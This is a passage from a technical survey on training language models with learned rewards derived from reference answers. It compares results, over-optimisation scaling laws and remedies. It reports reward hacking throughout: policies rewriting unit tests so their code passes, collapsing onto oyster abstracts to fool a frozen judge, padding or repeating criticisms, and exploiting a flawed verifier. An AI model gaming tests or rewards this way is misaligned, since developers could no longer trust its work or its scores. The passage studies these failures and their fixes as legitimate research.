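The table lists the main comparisons between rewards built from reference answers and rewards from a check. Scores are percentages, except for translation, where they are average COMET scores multiplied by 100. A dash means the comparison has no SFT score.

| Method | Policy | Task | Used as ground truth | Score with that check | Score with learned reward | SFT |
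|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (Hwang and colleagues) | LaCT 0.76B | Long documents | Match with real next tokens | 16.6 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Weighted embedding distance (Benechehab) | Qwen3 8B | Countdown | Equation check | about 50–55 | about 50–55 | — |
| Feature matching, EBFT (Jelassi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Programming | Unit tests | 53.5 | 54.8 | 48.3 |
| EBFT | Llama 3.2 1B | Translation | BLEU | 69.8 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
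| Classifier on reasoning (Fanconi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | School mathematics | Final answer | 89.0 | 85.8 | 70.1 |
| Classifier on reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | Final answer | 53.5 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Discriminator alone (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Fixing bugs | Unit tests | improved | no gain | little or no gain |
| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown | Equation check | 57.7 | 54.4 | 40.7 |
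| RARO | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepMath | Final answer | 66.2 | 57.5 | 42.3 |
| RAL, best judge (Bou and colleagues) | Qwen3 0.6B | Multiplication | Exact product | 93.8 | 94.9 | 0.5 |
| RAL, best judge | Qwen3 1.7B | Countdown-Code | Equation check | 85.8 | 87.8 | 44.9 |
| RAL, best judge | Qwen3 8B | Molecular formulas | Exact formula | 67.9 | 81.6 | 94.5 |
| VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Pro | Trained verifier | 65.9 | 67.2 | — |
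| Mean probability, RLPR (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Seven benchmarks | Rule-based verifier | 52.6 | 53.6 | — |
| CER (Xiao and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | Six benchmarks, after training on mathematics | Rule-based verifier | 51.1 | 50.8 | — |

The learned reward has the higher score in eight of the fifteen rows, but in four of those eight the ground-truth reward isn't an exact check of quality. BLEU can't verify a translation, a good continuation of a passage can use different tokens from the real one, and both verifiers make mistakes. A learned reward that beats one of these imperfect rewards may just be less noisy.

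The other four rows are EBFT on programming and RAL on its three tasks. EBFT's lead on programming could come from its larger search over settings, and RAL's leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code could come from its longer training and choice of judges. These leads are only 1 to 2 points. RAL's 14-point lead on molecular formulas is too large to explain this way, but SFT beat both rewards on that task, so the ground-truth run was far from the best result available.

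Thirteen of the rows use a Qwen policy. This is less worrying on Countdown than on standard mathematics benchmarks, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 2% of Countdown problems. Fanconi's classifier on school mathematics and RLPR on its seven benchmarks also have results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the ranking is the same as on Qwen.

Most of the tasks have short answers with only one or a few correct forms, so a reward that only recognises a match with the reference can do well. Programs can take many correct forms, and there the two rows disagree: EBFT matches the unit tests, while Damani's discriminator adds nothing. The comparison is unavoidably biased, because researchers can measure parity only on tasks that have a ground-truth check, and developers need learned rewards for tasks that lack one.

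The learned reward did better than SFT in every row with an SFT score except those for molecular formulas and bug fixing, though by only 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.9 on translation. When the ground-truth reward was an exact check and the training lengths were similar, the learned reward usually came close to the ground-truth reward's results or fell somewhat short of them.

### When every rollout fails

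A learned reward can be better than an exact check when the policy rarely solves a problem. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group fail 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). The policy learns nothing from those groups under a 0/1 reward, but a graded reward can still rank their wrong answers.

This helps if the better wrong answers lead towards right ones. Suppose the policy uses a sound method in 10% of attempts and gets a tenth of those right, while its other method never works. A graded reward that scores the sound method higher might raise its use to 90%. The policy then solves 9% of problems instead of 1%, even though it is no better at the method. The share of groups in which all eight rollouts fail drops from 92% to 47%, so an exact check can provide a training signal in more groups.

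The same partial credit can limit progress later in training. Egashira's near-miss check gave the full reward to wrong answers close to the target, so the policy earned no more reward for exact answers. A graded reward avoids this only if correct answers score higher than near misses, which embedding distance doesn't guarantee.

Sampling more rollouts is a simpler way to find a success. With 64 rollouts per group instead of eight, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has no successes in 53% of groups. If a learned reward needs a large judge, a fair comparison would give the run with the exact check enough extra rollouts to use the same amount of computation.

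Developers who have an exact check can also combine it with a learned reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), described in *Checking the Checkers*, uses a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only for groups in which every rollout fails the check. When that model's scores were the whole reward, the policy learned to exploit them. Using them only for failed groups prevented this.

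## How models exploit learned rewards, and the remedies

A developer can check a learned reward against outputs of known quality before training. But after a few hundred updates, the policy writes texts unlike those in the check, and it increasingly produces whatever scores highest, including texts that score highly by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without doing the task better, and over-optimisation when quality falls while the reward still rises.

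### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation with human graders is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true quality of an output and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to increase the score from one of the smaller models. That score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

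Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), the policy's divergence from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward peaks. The gain is back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and disappears when it reaches 55.

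Random noise in the reward cannot explain the fall. If the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold reward's variance, each extra point of score still brings 0.67 points of gold reward on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the learned reward is wrong by the same constant everywhere and so ranks every output correctly. Quality falls only if the errors grow in the direction that training moves the policy. For instance, if length predicts quality in the reward model's data, the policy may learn to write answers far longer than any in that data.

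More data helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The formula's shape fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. These were preference data, so the constants may differ for reference answers.

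Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

A better judge doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policy trained against a specially trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542 at that step, so a developer who looked only at step 460 would have rejected the judge that produced the higher peak.

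### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

The clearest test with reference answers is the abstract-writing experiment in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. The policy's prompt did not specify that the reference abstracts came from biomedicine. In one run, Bou and colleagues used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Haiku received a real abstract and a generated one and had to pick the real one. The policy got a reward of 1 whenever Haiku picked the wrong abstract. The judge's prompt, unlike the policy's, specified that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

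The reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on the Pacific oyster, a topic outside the target field. The wording varied, so a check for copied text would have missed this collapse onto one topic. The two abstracts printed in the paper report different doses and results, but both describe 28 days of exposure and oysters with a mean shell length of 57.2 mm. Haiku could identify the problem when asked about it directly. With a different prompt, it also measured how many abstracts were biomedical, which showed that the policy was writing outside the target field.

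A frozen judge that scores each abstract separately gives the policy no reason to vary its topics. If the judge mistakes oyster abstracts for references 95% of the time, and abstracts on the next best topic 90% of the time, the best policy always writes about oysters. A judge that keeps training can correct this. If 98% of the policy's abstracts are about a topic that almost never appears in the references, the judge can learn to use that topic to identify generated abstracts. In the run with a judge trained alongside the policy, the abstracts became biomedical but did not narrow to one topic.

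The two runs differ in more than whether the judge was frozen. They used different judge models, and Haiku compared pairs, whereas the trained judge gave each abstract a probability. Freezing a copy of the trained judge partway through would isolate the effect of freezing. The setup's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, did not prevent the collapse.

### Ways to exploit a similarity reward

A generic text can be fairly close to many references at once. Plashchinsky warns that templated answers may score well on embedding similarity without meeting the task's requirements. *DP-RFT* (2026) found a related problem when training models to write synthetic versions of private text. Rewarding embedding similarity alone brought the outputs closer to the private data but gave notably worse downstream results than a reward with an additional term.

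A policy can also raise its similarity score by writing more. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and explain their choice. Part of the reward was the similarity between the model's criticisms and a human's. At first they measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model learned to list far too many criticisms. If the human made three points, a list of 12 that includes all three has a recall of 1, while a list of three with two matches has 0.67. The F1 score, which also accounts for the share of the model's points that match, is higher for the shorter list, at 0.67 compared with 0.40.

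After longer training with F1, the model began repeating identical criticisms. Repetition can raise F1 if every copy of a correct point counts as another match. In response, the researchers instructed the language model that computes the similarity to look for repeated arguments first.

In tasks with many steps, a similarity reward can pay again and again for the same step. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, offer a direct fix for this. Their method, SCPO, trains agents to do household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld and to shop on a simulated website. The environment rewards only the final result, so a failed attempt normally gets no credit for its good steps. SCPO works as follows:

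1. It takes the longest successful rollout in the group as the reference.
2. A frozen model gives each step of a failed rollout a similarity M, from 0 to 1, to each step of the reference.
3. A match of at least 0.6 earns a credit of (M − 0.4)/0.6, but only if it reaches a position in the reference beyond every position already credited.

A failed rollout might open the fridge five times when the reference opens it once. At a similarity of 0.9, each match earns a reward of 0.83. A plain similarity reward would total 4.17, whereas SCPO rewards only one match, for a total of 0.83. The length of the reference therefore limits the total credit, however often the agent repeats itself.

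With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCPO succeeded on 93.7% of household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method it extends. Without the rule against repeated credit, success fell to 90.1%. This 3.6-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.1 points across SCPO's three runs, so it is only suggestive. The drop was much larger on tasks that involve placing two objects, from 90.9% to 77.8%.

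SCPO makes each training step about 10% longer. It needs a check of the final result and at least one success in the group to use as the reference. A developer with demonstrations could use one of them instead, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. SCPO also doesn't verify that the agent took the steps in a sensible order, because by default it orders them by text length, not time. It produced no clear improvement in preliminary tests on mathematics and code, probably because the similarity model could not reliably tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

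### Exact checkers and the editable test

A program that checks outputs can also miss errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained policies with GRPO against a flawed verifier. The verifier accepted 69.5% of test answers before training and 99.4% after, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled responses. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so GRPO only had to make an existing exploit more common.

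Damani and colleagues studied an exploit of this kind with VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), their method, which multiplies a verifier's score by a judge's score. In their Countdown-Code task, the policy receives two Python files, one for its solution to an arithmetic puzzle and one that tests the solution. It must return both files and leave the test unchanged. The training reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test, so a policy can pass by rewriting the test. The gold reward uses the original test, and the hacking rate is the average difference between the two rewards.

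A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the test result alone quickly stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Under VARL, the reward is v · D, where v is 1 if the returned test passes and D is the probability the judge assigns to the files being a demonstration. Hacking increased briefly around step 30, then fell to almost zero, and the policy's true accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the gold reward. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the judge treated it as a sign of generated output.

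Multiplying the scores matters here because adding them would still pay for cheating. The values of D below are illustrative.

| Output | v | D | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, multiplying the two scores gives them an average reward of 0.14, well above the 0.02 for cheating. Adding the scores gives them 0.90, below the 1.02 for cheating, and honest attempts then get the higher average reward only if they succeed more than 32% of the time. In the experiments, the choice between adding and multiplying mattered a great deal on Countdown-Code but little on bug fixing, where the two scores conflict less.

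Damani and colleagues also applied VARL to story writing, where the "verifier" was a language model judge that compared each generated story with a human one. Training on the judge's verdict alone made more than half of the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22% while keeping the stories varied. When the judge received the full text, its verdicts depended heavily on length, and story length swung widely during training. Giving the judge a summary of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable.

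### What the remedies cost

A KL penalty takes the least compute of the remedies, since it needs only the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, because a policy that had moved a given distance from its start earned the same gold reward with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

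The KL penalty also failed to prevent test editing. Without VARL, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. By a rough calculation, the penalty was too small to offset the gain from cheating. If the starting policy cheats 10% of the time, switching to cheating every time with the same methods adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while the pass rate may rise by 0.7. Cancelling that gain would take a coefficient of about 0.3, which would also hinder the learning of honest solutions.

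A model can start exploiting a learned reward when it has barely changed from its starting point. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal-reasoning model during GRPO training. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

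Gating gives the learned reward only when an output passes a check. It adds little computation, but it works only where a check is available, and outputs that fail get no partial credit. The check may cover only part of the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded similar criticisms only when the model had chosen the right answer, and the average score over their benchmarks was 64.8%, compared with 62.8% without this condition.

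Updating the reward model during training takes extra computation and sometimes new labels. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, a frozen reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, while one that they kept updating stayed accurate. Their full system, including the similarity scoring, made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter model. An adversarial judge needs no new labels, but it can require much more memory and may become unstable.

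Updates to the reward model also have to keep pace with the policy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a small reward model that is repeatedly updated to learn from a stronger expert model. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps after every update. The reward model was more resistant to over-optimisation when it also learned from the expert's written feedback.

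Held-out evaluation doesn't prevent exploitation, but it helps the developer decide when to stop training. For a run on MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues plotted held-out accuracy beside the learned reward, using accuracy only as a diagnostic. If the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, that is a warning that the reward no longer tracks accuracy. Where no automatic check exists, the main expense is human grading. With 200 graded answers and a quality rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so testing ten checkpoints requires 2,000 gradings. A language model is a cheaper grader, but it should not be the same model that judges answers during training. Damani and colleagues trained the story writer with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and evaluated it with GPT-5.5, though two language models may still share preferences.

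### Can a policy become better than its references?

A similarity reward is highest at the reference answer, so it also rewards copying any mistakes in that answer. Plashchinsky acknowledges that the policy cannot systematically outperform the reference writer on this measure and will reproduce that writer's errors and biases. The embedding model adds its own errors, for example by handling numbers poorly.

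A judge can also learn faults from its example answers. In Damani and colleagues' Countdown-Code data, 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would cheat 10% of the time. If the policy cheated only 1% of the time, an optimal judge would give a cheating output D = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91, which would encourage more cheating. VARL's final cheating rate of 1% suggests that the judge had not learned the proportion exactly, or that the policy had almost stopped producing cheating outputs for the judge to score.

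*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of learning to answer questions that have several correct answers when each demonstration shows only one. It assumes that the rule for correctness belongs to a known set of candidate rules. Likelihood maximisation can fail here, but another method learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. It is not guaranteed to do better than the demonstrator.

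Some rewards can still produce a policy that makes fewer mistakes than its references. If 80% of the reference answers to a question are right and the other 20% contain different mistakes, a policy that matches their distribution is right 80% of the time. Under an exact-match reward, however, an answer's average reward is the share of references that match it, so the best policy always gives the right answer. This fails if most of the references make the same mistake. When each prompt has only one reference, the policy must also generalise across prompts, and Zhu and Kang's results show how much harm fixed wrong references can do.

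*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that SFT implicitly learns a reward for each token, recovers this reward from the trained model and uses it for further training. The method consistently improved on SFT across four base models and four tests of instruction following. A policy can therefore learn more from demonstrations than SFT extracts, but improving on SFT doesn't show that the policy can outperform the people or models that wrote the demonstrations.

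A policy might also surpass its references by producing outputs with more of whatever makes the references good. These outputs would score higher than the references, but so would outputs that exploit the reward, like the overlong responses that PARED's frozen discriminator scored above demonstrations. Distinguishing improvement from exploitation requires information from outside the references, such as human comparisons or a verifier. In bug fixing, for example, VARL's unit tests can reward a correct program that no demonstrator wrote, while its judge keeps the edits similar in style to human ones.
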